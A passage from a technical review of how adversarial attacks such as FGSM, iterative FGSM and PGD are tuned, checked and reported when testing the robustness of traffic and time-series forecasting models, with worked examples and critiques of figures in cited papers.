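If the attack starts from the original input and takes $N$ steps of $\varepsilon/N$, a value can reach the edge of its range only if all $N$ signs agree. If 100 of 500 signs point the other way, the value ends $0.6\varepsilon$ from where it started. No value can leave the $\varepsilon$ range with these steps, so clipping to that range has no effect.

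Larger steps let the attack recover when its early steps go in the wrong direction. Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $N = 10$, and that the sign for one input is negative for three steps and positive for the remaining seven. With steps of $\varepsilon/N$, the perturbation to this input ends at +0.04. Ali and colleagues use steps of $5\varepsilon/N$ in an attack of their own design. With steps of that size, the perturbation would reach +0.1 by the seventh step and stay there.

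Their experiments suggest that this matters in practice. One experiment required the same perturbation for every state in the window and heavily penalized impossible combinations of inflow and outflow. On an ST-ResNet with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the adversarial loss was about 100 with PGD but as high as 145 with FGSM and i-FGSM. According to their formulas, PGD differs from i-FGSM only in step size. A likely explanation is that the penalty made the gradient's signs flip often, so many of i-FGSM's 500 tiny steps cancelled out. Their list of attack settings gives $\varepsilon$ and $N$ but not $\alpha$, so it doesn't show how much larger PGD's steps were.

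Small steps are an even worse choice with a random start, because a value may then have to travel as far as $2\varepsilon$, from one edge of the range to the other. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) ran PGD for 40 iterations with steps of $2\varepsilon/40$, which is just enough to cover that distance. Su and colleagues used ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, which cover only $\varepsilon$, so a value that starts at $-0.8\varepsilon$ and moves up at every step ends at $+0.2\varepsilon$. If no gradient sign changes during the attack, the half of the values that start on the side the attack pushes them toward reach the edge. The other half end up spread evenly between 0 and $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the push, so the average change is only $0.75\varepsilon$.

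Their results on road-occupancy data fit this calculation remarkably well. The table gives the rise in mean squared error for the four forecasters that they attacked:

| Forecaster | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreTS | 4.8% | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| TimesNet | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.8% |
| iTransformer | 4.1% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| SegRNN | 0.3% | 0.3% | −0.8% |

FGSM and iterative FGSM did equally well, as they should if the gradient's signs do not change between iterations. On the three models that reacted noticeably, PGD had about three quarters of the effect of the other two. Its step size is a more likely cause than a general weakness on traffic data. The figures also understate the effect of all three attacks, because Su and colleagues wanted one perturbation per time step and picked at random among those computed for overlapping windows. The resulting mixture was not optimal for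 any window.

Very large steps, by contrast, make the forecast oscillate, by 0.022 in the two-input example with a step of 0.02. Starting with large steps and shrinking them once the loss stops improving avoids most of this trade-off.

### Iterations, restarts and the best iterate

The computation an iterative attack needs grows in proportion to the number of iterations, $N$. Ali and colleagues ran i-FGSM and PGD for 500 iterations and FGSM for one, and they also varied $N$ from 100 to 1,000. At 500 iterations, an attack on the 48 windows of one day takes 24,000 forward and backward passes, and ten restarts raise that to 240,000. This is feasible for small networks, and an attacker on a half-hourly system has up to half an hour for each window.

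The effect of raising $N$ depends on the step rule. If $\alpha$ is fixed, more iterations make the search longer. If $\alpha = \varepsilon/N$, the total distance stays at $\varepsilon$ and the steps get smaller. Under this rule, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $N = 500$, each step is equivalent to 0.1 taxis.

Restarts help because each random start can lead to a different local optimum. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness.

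Whatever the settings, the attack should store the best perturbation it finds and return that one, because the last one can be worse. In the example, stopping after nine steps would have returned 0.284, although the attack had already reached 0.306. In a batch, the tester has to store the best perturbation for each window separately, since windows reach their best loss at different iterations. If the unaltered window is also a candidate, the attack can never do worse on its own objective than no attack.

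*Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) evaluates a classifier whose predictions vary from run to run, and notes that even a clean image will probably be rejected at least once if it is tested enough times. Similarly, when a forecaster samples its forecasts, the most damaging of 5,000 attack runs will have a high error partly by chance. Rerunning the chosen perturbation with fresh random draws gives a fair measure of the error it causes.

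### How much iteration adds: the TimesFM comparison

The TimesFM experiment of Ma and colleagues allows a direct comparison, because all three attacks used the same data, target and perturbation scale (0.2). The model received 256 hours of electricity demand and forecast the next 48. The table repeats their mean absolute errors and adds the other two measures:

| Attack | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Variance explained (R²) |
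|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.257 | 0.182 | 77.4% |
| FGSM | 0.534 | 0.454 | 43.5% |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.651 | 0.628 | 21.8% |
| PGD | 0.665 | 0.673 | 16.1% |

FGSM added 0.277 to the mean absolute error, iterative FGSM added 0.394 (42% more than FGSM), and PGD added 0.408. Most of PGD's gain over FGSM therefore came from taking many steps, and little came from its other differences. PGD added 80% more squared error than FGSM, a wider gap than in absolute error, which suggests that iteration mainly increased the large errors.

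Testing a crowd-flow model with FGSM alone can badly understate the damage. The exact percentages are less useful than this conclusion. Ma and colleagues don't give a step size or number of iterations, so readers can't tell whether the iterative attacks had converged. The table also reports the distance from the true demand rather than from the attacks' target of 0, so an attack that overshot its target could look stronger than it was.

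TimesFM may also be an unusual case. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked four large pretrained forecasters with 300 iterations of PGD on eight datasets and averaged the results over a range of budgets. The attack raised TimesFM's error by 15 to 49 times its clean value, depending on the dataset, but raised the error of the other three by at most 1.63 times the clean value.

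### Checking that the search has converged

A weak result from an iterative attack can mean that the model is robust or that the search stopped too early. Some checks use only existing runs. A plot of the attacker's best loss so far against the iteration number should flatten well before the last iteration. With steps of $\varepsilon/N$, the curve often cannot flatten early, because values that always move in the same direction reach their limits only at the last step. PGD should also do at least as well as FGSM on the attacker's loss, since one of its restarts can begin from the FGSM perturbation. The PGD results of Su and colleagues would have failed this check.

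The next test is to vary the number of PGD steps and random restarts. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* compares 100 with 1,000 steps on two sets of images and finds that the classifier's accuracy under attack drops only marginally with the larger number. Several random restarts also make little difference. Halving and doubling the step size is a similar test that takes little compute.

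Repeating a targeted attack with a larger budget is a further check on the search. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that beyond a certain budget the forecasts stopped getting closer to the target and sometimes moved away from it, which they attribute to oversteering. Any perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so if the forecast moves away, the search missed the best perturbation. Including the smaller budget's result among the starting points and storing the best iterate would have prevented the forecasts from moving away.

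A search can converge on a wrong answer if the gradients are misleading, a problem known as gradient masking. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* takes its stable results as a sign that gradient masking is absent, but stability is not enough to rule it out because every restart relies on the same gradients. Some forecasters sort their inputs into bins before processing them, and the derivative within a bin is zero, so it is worth checking how many derivatives are zero before trusting a good score.

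The most informative test is to run an attack that uses no gradients. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did this with SimBA, which tries changes in random order and keeps those that help. On TimeMoE, a forecaster that sends each input through only some of its subnetworks, SimBA did more damage than PGD on all eight datasets. On the Loop Seattle traffic data, SimBA raised the error by 39% and PGD by 25%; on the Jena weather data, SimBA raised it by 41% and PGD by 4%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that switching between subnetworks disrupts the gradients, and count this as a form of implicit robustness. But an attacker who knows the model can also run SimBA, so PGD's 4% mainly reflects the limits of PGD and understates how far TimeMoE's forecasts can be pushed.

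## Choosing the budget and reading how damage grows with it

The tester has to choose the budget ε for FGSM, iterative FGSM and PGD. A value such as 0.1 means little until the tester converts it into vehicles or miles per hour.

### What ε is worth in vehicles and speeds

Ali and colleagues scale their counts so that one unit equals 1,000 movements. A budget of ε therefore lets the attacker change each count by up to 1,000ε. Their budgets of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1 correspond to 10, 30, 50, 70 and 100 vehicles per cell and direction in each half hour. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can change each of the 2,048 counts in one city-wide state by up to 100, for a total of up to 204,800 falsified movements per state and about 1.23 million in a six-state window.

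Whether 100 vehicles is a large change depends on how many a cell normally has. A published test should therefore report the median count per cell next to ε, which anyone with the dataset can compute. The average can be roughly guessed from the fleet size of about 34,000 taxis. If all of them were on the road and each crossed three cell borders in half an hour, the 1,024 cells would have about 100 arrivals each. On that guess, ε = 0.1 lets the attacker double the flow of an average cell or reduce it to zero. The relative change varies widely across the city. A busy cell with 800 arrivals changes by an eighth, while a cell on the outskirts can go from 5 to 105.

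Forecast error is a more reliable comparison. The best model of Zhang, Zheng and Qi had a root-mean-square error of 16.69 on this dataset, so a change of 100 is about six times the model's typical error.

The cap at 1,000 complicates the conversion for the busiest cells. A cell with 1,400 movements enters the model as 1. An attacker who edits the scaled data can subtract 0.1 to get 0.9, but one who has to change the traffic itself must remove 500 vehicles to get the same input.

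For road sensors, Liu, Liu and Jiang scale the speeds to the range from 0 to 1 and set ε = 0.5, which is half the range. If the scale runs from 0 to 70 mph, a reading of 65 can become 30. The attacker can also set every reading of a sensor to the middle of the scale, which erases all the information the sensor provides. They limit the attack to 10% of the sensors, but the changes at those sensors can be large.

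### Why budgets from different papers do not compare

The two common ways of scaling data give ε different meanings. Min-max scaling divides by the distance between the smallest and largest values, and z-score scaling divides by the standard deviation σ. The largest change in original units is therefore

$$\varepsilon\,(x_{\max} - x_{\min}) \quad\text{or}\quad \varepsilon\,\sigma$$

In a hypothetical dataset with speeds from 0 to 70 mph and a standard deviation of 10 mph, ε = 0.1 lets an attacker change a reading by up to 7 mph under min-max scaling, but only 1 mph under z-score scaling. If two papers using these scalings report the same error at ε = 0.1, the model tested with z-score scaling is much more fragile. Min-max budgets also depend on the most extreme readings, so one faulty value of 140 mph would double the budget for every sensor. If a study standardises each sensor separately,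 sensors with variable speeds get a larger budget in mph than those with steady speeds.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input series, aiming to treat series on different scales consistently. This would work with the standard deviation, but the variance is in squared units. For speeds with a standard deviation of 10 mph, the variance is 100 and ε = 0.25 allows changes of 25 mph. The same speeds in km/h have a variance of about 259, so ε = 0.25 allows changes of 65 km/h, or 40 mph. If their code follows the printed formula and works on unscaled data, the attack's strength depends on the unit of measurement.

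A tester can avoid all of this by stating the budget in vehicles or mph, together with the scaling.

### What "imperceptible" can mean for counts

The idea of an invisible change comes from work on images. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range per pixel, as an example of a limit for images. The same fraction of the TaxiBJ scale is 31 vehicles, which would be obvious in a cell that usually has five but not noticeable in a cell with 800. Liu, Liu and Jiang also describe their constraint as imperceptible to humans, but with ε = 0.5 an attacker could turn any photograph uniformly grey.

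For counts, a more useful standard is whether the change stays within the normal variation for that place and time. On TaxiBJ, a forecast that averages past counts from the same time of the week has a root-mean-square error of 57.69, which roughly measures this variation. If an attacker adds or subtracts 100 vehicles in every cell, with signs unrelated to the ordinary variation, the citywide error rises to about 115, which an operator monitoring it would easily notice. Changes of 10 vehicles raise it only to about 58.5. A change of 100 might therefore go unnoticed in a single cell but be detected when it occurs in all of them. This calculation ignores clipping at zero. Because variation differs from cell to cell, a better budget would be a fixed multiple of each cell's own standard deviation.

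Carlini and colleagues say that a suitable ε depends on the task and ask testers to justify their choice. They also defend the simple per-value limit, arguing that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too. This is less certain for traffic data, where a realistic attacker may face restrictions that the per-value limit leaves out. Those restrictions can only shrink the set of allowed perturbations, and they may rule out the most damaging one.

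### How damage grows in a linear model

The two-input forecaster from the previous section, $F(a,b) = 0.8a - 0.3b + 0.05$, forecasts 0.18 for $a = 0.20$ and $b = 0.10$. If the true value is 0.16, the clean error $r$ is 0.02, or 20 taxis.

The previous section derived the largest squared error that an attacker can cause in a linear forecaster with weights $w_i$. With $S = \sum_i |w_i|$, its square root, the largest absolute error, is

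$$E(\varepsilon) = |r| + \varepsilon S$$

and the squared error expands to

$$E(\varepsilon)^2 = r^2 + 2|r|S\,\varepsilon + S^2\varepsilon^2$$

In the example, $S = 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1$. The absolute error is $0.02 + 0.055 = 0.075$ at ε = 0.05 and $0.02 + 0.11 = 0.13$ at ε = 0.1. Doubling the budget raises the absolute error by 73% and triples the squared error, from 0.0056 to 0.0169. Compared with no attack, ε = 0.1 makes the absolute error 6.5 times as large and the squared error 42 times as large. Even a perfectly linear model therefore produces a steep, upward-curving plot of squared error, so this shape does not mean that the model suddenly fails at some budget. The root mean squared error is easier to read because it grows almost in a straight line once the clean error is small compared with the error added by the attack.

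The slope $S$ is more informative than the error at any one budget. A forecaster that just repeats the latest count has $S = 1$, because a false count of 100 extra taxis produces a forecast that is 100 too high. Averaging the last six counts also gives $S = 1$. Continuing the latest trend, with the forecast $2x^t - x^{t-1}$, gives $S = 3$. In fact, any linear forecaster that correctly continues a steady flow, whatever its level, has weights that sum to 1, so its $S$ cannot be less than 1. If a neural network's error grows by 100 vehicles as the budget grows by 100, it is no more fragile than repeating the last count. (A forecaster that ignores recent data has $S = 0$ and is immune to these attacks, but on TaxiBJ such a forecast has more than three times the error of the best model.)

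For a neural network, the weights are the derivatives at the current window, so $S$ differs between windows and between forecast cells. The law also assumes that the whole perturbation targets one forecast. When one perturbation targets 2,048 forecasts at once, the average error usually grows more slowly, because the best sign for one cell is wrong for another.

In a targeted attack, the distance to the target shrinks in the same way. If the forecast starts at a distance $d$ from the target, the attacker can reduce the distance to $|d| - \varepsilon S$ at best. This reaches zero at $\varepsilon = |d|/S$, and a larger budget doesn't help the attacker further.

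### Where the line bends

Limits on the inputs flatten the curve. In the example, the attacker raises $a$ and lowers $b$. At ε = 0.1, $b$ reaches zero, its lower limit, so from there only raising $a$ adds to the error and the slope drops from 1.1 to 0.8. At ε = 0.8, $a$ reaches the cap of 1 and the error stops growing.

| Budget ε | In vehicles | Error by the linear law | Largest possible error | Its square |
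|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.0004 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.0056 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.0169 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.240 | 0.210 | 0.0441 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 0.900 | 0.690 | 0.4761 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.120 | 0.690 | 0.4761 |

On a real grid, this starts at the smallest budgets because an empty cell can only gain vehicles. If the attacker needs to lower the count in that cell, he can't use it.

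Limits on the output have a similar effect. If the last layer restricts forecasts to between 0 and 1 and the true value is 0.16, the error cannot exceed 0.84. The layer's derivative is also close to zero near either end of the range, which makes the gradient harder to use. In practice, a model's output can have narrower limits. In the work of Ali and colleagues, none of the three architectures reproduced the chosen targets exactly, even at ε = 1.

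Curvature can bend the line either way. To second order, the forecast changes by

$$w^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives. The second term grows with the square of ε, so it matters little for small budgets and may dominate for large ones. In a network of ReLU units the slope changes at the points where units switch on or off. The curve steepens if the perturbation switches on units that react strongly to the altered inputs, and flattens if it switches them off.

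Liu, Liu and Jiang derive a ceiling for this growth in graph-based forecasters. If $Z$ and $Z'$ are the model's outputs on the clean and the altered data, then

$$\|Z - Z'\|_2^2 \le (\lambda\beta C)^{2L}\,\varepsilon^2\,\eta$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $\lambda$ limits the size of each layer's weights, $\beta$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, $C$ is the largest number of neighbours of any sensor, and $\eta$ is the number of altered sensors. Taking the square root gives an upper bound on the change in output that is linear in ε, although the change itself need not be linear.

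The ceiling is too high to predict actual damage. Take two layers, $\lambda = \beta = 1$, ten neighbours, 32 altered sensors and ε = 0.5. The right-hand side is then 80,000. An hour's forecast for PEMS-BAY has 3,900 values, and if all of them lie between 0 and 1, the left-hand side cannot exceed 3,900. (The proof also treats ε as a limit on a sensor's whole history. With a separate limit on each of its 12 readings, the ceiling is 12 times as high.)

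### Worst-case damage cannot fall

The point made earlier about FGSM, that a larger budget cannot make the best perturbation worse, holds for any measure of damage $D$ and any two budgets $\varepsilon_1 \le \varepsilon_2$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_1} D(\delta) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_2} D(\delta)$$

Any perturbation allowed under a smaller budget is also allowed under a larger one, so if the measured error falls as the budget grows, the attack has missed a more damaging perturbation that was available to it. This happens with FGSM on the TaxiBJ perceptron and with the attack on PEMS-BAY, where the error dips slightly at the largest budgets.

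When a larger budget causes a smaller error, the attack may have searched badly or optimised something other than the measured error. A grey-box attack pushes the forecast away from a substitute label, but the tester measures error against the true future. A larger budget can therefore improve the attack's own objective and still cause a smaller true error. Plotting both the objective and the true error against the budget separates the two explanations.

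Carlini and colleagues include a version of the rule in their checklist of common flaws, where they advise testers to verify that a larger budget strictly increases the attack's success rate and to plot success against budget until it reaches 100%. A strict increase is too much to require for forecasters, since the largest possible error in the table above is the same at ε = 0.8 and ε = 1. A rising curve also doesn't prove that an attack is good. A weak search can improve with every increase in ε and still stay far below the worst case throughout, and Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy their whole list.

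Their list also includes a test with very large perturbations, under which a classifier should do no better than random guessing. A forecasting model has no equivalent of guessing, but at ε = 1 the attacker can replace the input window with any other, including any window in the dataset. The tester can therefore feed the model a quiet Sunday night when the real window is a Monday rush hour, and repeat this with many recorded windows. The largest error found this way is a lower bound on the worst-case error. If PGD at ε = 1 does less damage than a swapped window, PGD has failed to find the worst case.

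The number or size of the steps has to increase with the budget ε. According to Carlini and colleagues, the number of iterations an attack needs is generally proportional to ε divided by the step size. Liu, Liu and Jiang use five steps of 0.1 by default, which can move an input by at most 0.5. If these settings stay fixed while ε rises, the attack can't use any budget above 0.5, and the damage curve flattens because of the settings rather than the model.

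A tester can also read the curve in the other direction to find the budget an attacker needs to cause a given amount of damage. In the example, an error of 100 taxis requires $\varepsilon = (0.10 - 0.02)/1.1 \approx 0.073$, or 73 taxis per count. The tester then has to choose a threshold for unacceptable error instead of a single ε. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2020) use a line search followed by a binary search to find the smallest ε at which an attack on an image classifier succeeds. A binary search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. This is true of the best possible attack but not always of the one the tester runs, so it makes sense to plot the curve first.

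### What happened as the budget rose for foundation models

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues varied two budgets for their pretrained forecasters: the size of the change, ε, and the share of input steps the attacker may alter, $r$. With 128 input steps and $r = 0.25$, the attacker alters the last 32. Untargeted attacks did more damage as either budget rose. The growth law predicts this if $S$ includes only the inputs the attacker may alter.

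The law also suggests that each increase in the share of altered readings should add less damage, since Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that the forecasts depend most on the latest readings, and their attack alters those first. But a fixed share of a longer window contains more readings. When they extended the window from 128 to 512 steps with $r = 0.5$, the number of altered steps rose from 64 to 256, and the error under PGD rose more than sevenfold. Anyone comparing models with different window lengths should therefore report the number of altered values as well as the share.

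How steeply the error rose depended as much on the dataset as on the model. Under the gradient-free attack SimBA, the forecaster Moirai stayed stable on US births data but deteriorated markedly on data from an IT monitoring system, so a growth curve from one city is weak evidence about another.

The growth law also partly explains why their targeted attacks level off, because a forecast that has reached its target cannot get any closer.

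Averaged over all budgets, some of their attacks did worse than no attack. When they aimed PGD at a forecast half as large as the original, the distance to the target grew by 76% for the model UniTS. When the target changed only the last quarter of the forecast, the distance became about seven times as large as before the attack. They suggest that these models smooth their forecasts, which makes it hard to change one part without disturbing the rest. Smoothing could explain why an attack has no effect, but not why it increases the distance, since the attacker can always leave the data unchanged.

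A poor search by PGD is one possible cause, but SimBA ended up about six times as far from the same target on UniTS. SimBA keeps only changes that help the attacker, so a poor search should at worst have left the forecast unchanged. The attacks may therefore have optimised a different distance from the one reported. If so, the negative results are weak evidence of how well UniTS resists targeted attacks.

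## Measuring the damage and reporting it

A tester can compare an attacked forecast with the traffic that followed, with the forecast on unaltered data, or with the forecast the attacker wanted. These comparisons can give conflicting results. Suppose traffic will move at 60 mph, the model forecasts 55, and the attacker wants it to forecast 70. If the attack moves the forecast to 63, the forecast has shifted by 8 mph and is 7 mph from the target instead of 15. But the attack has also made the forecast more accurate, reducing its error from 5 mph to 3.

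### Error against the true future

Let $e_i = F_i(x+\delta) - y_i$ be the error of one forecast value, and let $M$ be the number of such values over all places, future steps and test windows. The usual measures are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i |e_i|, \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i e_i^2, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\text{MSE}}$$

The mean absolute error (MAE) and root-mean-square error (RMSE) are in vehicles or mph, and the mean squared error (MSE) is in squared units. RMSE gives more weight to large errors than MAE does, so the two can rank attacks differently. On METR-LA, one attack by Liu, Liu and Jiang produced an MAE of 7.72 and an RMSE of 13.67. Ordinary PGD on the sensors with the most neighbours produced a higher MAE, 7.90, but a lower RMSE, 13.37.

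RMSE can never be smaller than MAE on the same values, so comparing the two can reveal some reporting mistakes. For the graph-based forecaster STGCN, Liu, Liu and Jiang list two attacks with MAEs of 9.34 and 10.26 but an RMSE of 5.17 for both. The RMSE without an attack is also 5.17, so they probably copied that value into the wrong rows.

None of these measures shows the direction of the error. A speed forecast that is 20 mph too low predicts a jam that isn't there, and one that is 20 mph too high misses a real one, but both have the same MAE. The average of $e_i$, with the signs kept, shows the direction if the attack pushes most forecasts the same way.

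### Shift from the clean forecast

The mean shift replaces the true future with the forecast on unaltered data:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i |F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)|$$

Liu, Liu and Jiang call this shift "local" MAE, although they average it over every sensor in the network. It can be computed without future values, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts got worse. If $C$ is the clean MAE and $S$ the shift, the attacked MAE can be anywhere between $|S - C|$ and $S + C$.

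On PEMS-BAY, the attack shifted the forecasts by 5.16 mph on average and raised the MAE by 4.16 mph. On METR-LA, the same attack shifted them by 2.65 mph and raised the MAE by 1.37 mph, about half the shift. The clean MAE on METR-LA was 6.35 mph, so the model's error was often larger than the shift, and many of the shifts must have moved forecasts closer to the true speeds.

### Distance to the attacker's target

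Ali and colleagues measure the squared distance between the attacked forecast and the target. Even without an attack, this distance is not zero, and it differs between models because their clean forecasts differ. Suppose an attack moves model A's forecast from 200 vehicles per cell away from the target to 120, and model B's from 130 to 110. B's forecast ends closer mostly because it started closer; the attack moved it by only 20 vehicles per cell, compared with 80 for A's. A tester who compares only the final distances would wrongly conclude that B is more vulnerable.

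The value at ε = 0 therefore has to appear next to every targeted result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues include it in their score by dividing the reduction in distance by the starting distance. The score is 1 if the forecast hits the target, 0 if the attack has no effect and negative if the forecast moves away. Model A would score 0.40 and model B 0.15. With squared distances, the same attacks would score 0.64 and 0.28, so researchers also have to state whether they square the distances.

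### Large errors at a few places

All the measures so far average over the whole city, which can hide an attack on one road. Suppose every forecast in a network of 325 sensors is wrong by 2 mph. One attack raises the error to 40 mph at only three sensors, while another adds 0.35 mph to the error at every sensor. Both raise the average error to about 2.35 mph.

| Measure (mph) | No attack | Three sensors hit | Small error everywhere |
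|---|---|---|---|
| City-wide MAE | 2.00 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| City-wide RMSE | 2.00 | 4.33 | 2.35 |
| MAE at the three sensors | 2.00 | 40.00 | 2.35 |

The city-wide MAE is the same for both attacks, although one of them makes three forecasts useless. RMSE distinguishes the attacks better, but it doesn't show where the damage is. If an attack affects only $K$ of $N$ sensors, the city-wide MAE rises by $K/N$ times the rise in MAE at those sensors. For three of 325 sensors, $K/N$ is 0.9%.

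*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* therefore scores the attack only on the set $S_t$ of sensors the attacker cares about:

$$\text{MAE}_{S_t} = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} |\hat{Y}_i - Y_i|$$

The paper's attacks target a connected stretch of five sensors. A norm-limited attack on Graph WaveNet raised the MAE on such a stretch of PEMS-BAY from 1.9 to 6.1 mph. If no other forecast changed, the network-wide MAE would have risen by less than 0.07 mph. The paper uses the network-wide error to measure how well the attack stays hidden, which is a better use for it than measuring harm.

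The tester has to choose the target sensors before running the attack. If the tester picks the three worst of 325 sensors afterwards, their errors will be large even on clean data. Averaging over time hides damage just as averaging over sensors does, because an attack that ruins the forecasts for one rush hour barely changes the average error over a month. A report can also give the error for the attacked hours, or the 95th percentile of the error over all windows.

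### Two kinds of percentage

Liu, Liu and Jiang report that their attack on PEMS-BAY degrades performance by 67.8%. The MAE rose from 1.975 to 6.1329, more than three times its clean value, so this figure looks too small. They divided the rise by the attacked error:

$$\frac{6.1329 - 1.975}{6.1329} = 67.8\%$$

Dividing by the clean error, as one normally does for an increase, gives

$$\frac{6.1329 - 1.975}{1.975} = 210.5\%$$

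If $C$ is the clean error and $A$ is the attacked error, their percentage is $1 - C/A$, which stays below 100% unless the clean forecast is perfect ($C = 0$). The usual percentage is $A/C - 1$, which has no upper limit.

| Attacked error as a multiple of clean error | Rise divided by attacked error | Rise divided by clean error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3.105 (PEMS-BAY) | 67.8% | 210.5% |
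| 10 | 90% | 900% |
| 50 | 98% | 4,900% |

The two measures are close for small rises and diverge for large ones. Su and colleagues and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues divide by the clean error, so their figures can't be compared with the 67.8% without a conversion. If $q$ is the rise divided by the attacked error, the rise divided by the clean error is $q/(1-q)$. Dividing by the attacked error can make large differences look small. The rises for TimesFM, which are 15 to 49 times the clean error, would become 94% to 98%.

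Even the usual percentage can mislead, because it depends on how accurate the model was before the attack. Liu, Liu and Jiang conclude that their attack gets weaker for more distant forecasts, since their percentage falls from 75.9% at five minutes to 67.8% at an hour. But the rise in MAE was 3.00 mph at five minutes and 4.16 at an hour. The percentage fell because the clean error doubled, and dividing by the clean error would also show a fall, from 316% to 211%. (The hour-ahead figures are identical to the headline figures for PEMS-BAY, so the headline result probably describes the most distant forecast and not the average over the hour.)

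Reporting damage as a percentage can also reverse a comparison between models. In Su and colleagues' experiments on electricity consumption, FGSM raised iTransformer's MSE by 8.7% and TimesNet's by 6.6%. TimesNet's absolute increase was larger (0.017 compared with 0.014), but it was a smaller percentage because TimesNet's clean error was much higher.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues warn that their relative score exaggerates an attack's effect when the clean error is very low, and they also plot absolute errors. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* compares defences by absolute error for a similar reason. The simplest solution is to report the clean and attacked errors side by side, so readers can compute whichever percentage they want.

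### Random noise of the same size

To judge how much the gradient contributes to an attack, readers need to know how much error random changes of the same size cause. FGSM moves almost every input by exactly ε, so the matching baseline randomly adds or subtracts ε at each input. The baseline should alter the same sensors as the attack, use the same clipping and run on the same windows. If the attack keeps the most damaging of 20 restarts, a fair baseline also keeps the most damaging of 20 noise draws.

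An attack's measured strength relative to random noise depends on the kind of noise used. For a forecaster that averages the last six counts, an attack with a budget of 100 vehicles per count shifts the forecast by 100. Noise that randomly adds or subtracts 100 from each count typically shifts it by $100/\sqrt{6} \approx 41$, so the attack is about 2.4 times as strong. Noise drawn uniformly between −100 and 100 typically shifts it by only about 24, because most draws are well inside the limits, and this makes the attack appear about four times as strong as noise.

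A second baseline is to raise all inputs by ε or lower them all by ε. This does exactly as much damage to the averaging forecaster as the best attack does. If the same is true of a neural network, an attacker doesn't need its gradients, and the test has mostly shown that the forecast rises and falls with its inputs.

The "PGD-Random" baseline of Liu, Liu and Jiang applies PGD to randomly chosen sensors rather than adding random noise, so it tests their method of choosing sensors and not the benefit of using the gradient.

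*Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025) tests a traffic-flow model called TSFusion separately under Gaussian noise, missing data and adversarial attacks. Adversarial training slightly improved the model's robustness to Gaussian noise, but there was no strong evidence that the training helped with missing data. A tester therefore can't assume that robustness to one kind of corruption carries over to another.

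### Repeated runs

Test results vary randomly with the model's initial weights, the attack's random starts, and any noise in the substitute label. Repeating only the attack shows how reliable it is on one trained model. To claim that one architecture is more robust than another, a tester has to retrain both several times with different random seeds.

In the white-box test of Liu, Liu and Jiang, four simple ways of choosing the sensors led to MAEs between 6.148 and 6.172. They give no standard deviations for this experiment, so the order of the four may well be due to chance. Their standard deviations for defended models are as high as 0.038, which is more than the difference between the highest and lowest of the four MAEs. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* repeats its defence comparison with several seeds in three of 15 settings, where it finds standard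 deviations of up to 0.4. Some of the differences it reports in the other 12 settings are no larger than that.

Repeated runs are needed even when there are many test windows. Neighbouring windows share most of their readings, so their errors are strongly correlated, and an error bar that treats them as independent will be too narrow. Resampling whole days is safer. It also helps to compare the clean and attacked errors window by window, because the difference varies less than either error.

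### Original units

Converting errors back to vehicles or mph prevents misreadings of scaled values. Ali and colleagues, for instance, give no unit for their adversarial losses of about 100 and 145 on ST-ResNet. If forecasts and targets lie between 0 and 1, the mean squared distance per value can't exceed 1, so the losses can hardly be averages on the scaled data. If they are sums over all 2,048 values of a state, a loss of 100 means a typical distance of 221 vehicles per count. If they are averages in original units, the same loss means a typical distance of 10 vehicles. The formula in the paper fits the sum better, but the two readings differ by a factor of 22, so the paper should state the unit.

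An error in mph can be a poor guide to the consequences of an attack on speed forecasts, because travel time depends on the inverse of speed. Over five miles, a forecast of 58 mph instead of 68 adds about 45 seconds to the predicted journey, while a forecast of 10 mph instead of 20 adds 15 minutes. The MAE is 10 mph in both cases. Tests used to draw conclusions about route choice should also report the error in minutes.

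### Missing readings stored as zeros

Some road-sensor files, including METR-LA, store a missing reading as a speed of 0. If the tester treats these zeros as real speeds, they distort both the clean error and the measured damage. Suppose that every true speed is 60 mph, the model forecasts 60 throughout, and 4% of the recorded future values are placeholder zeros. The placeholders alone raise the clean MAE from 0 to 2.4 mph. If an attack then lowers all forecasts to 30 mph, the error rises by 30 mph on the real readings but falls by 30 mph on the placeholders, so the MAE rises by only 27.6 mph.

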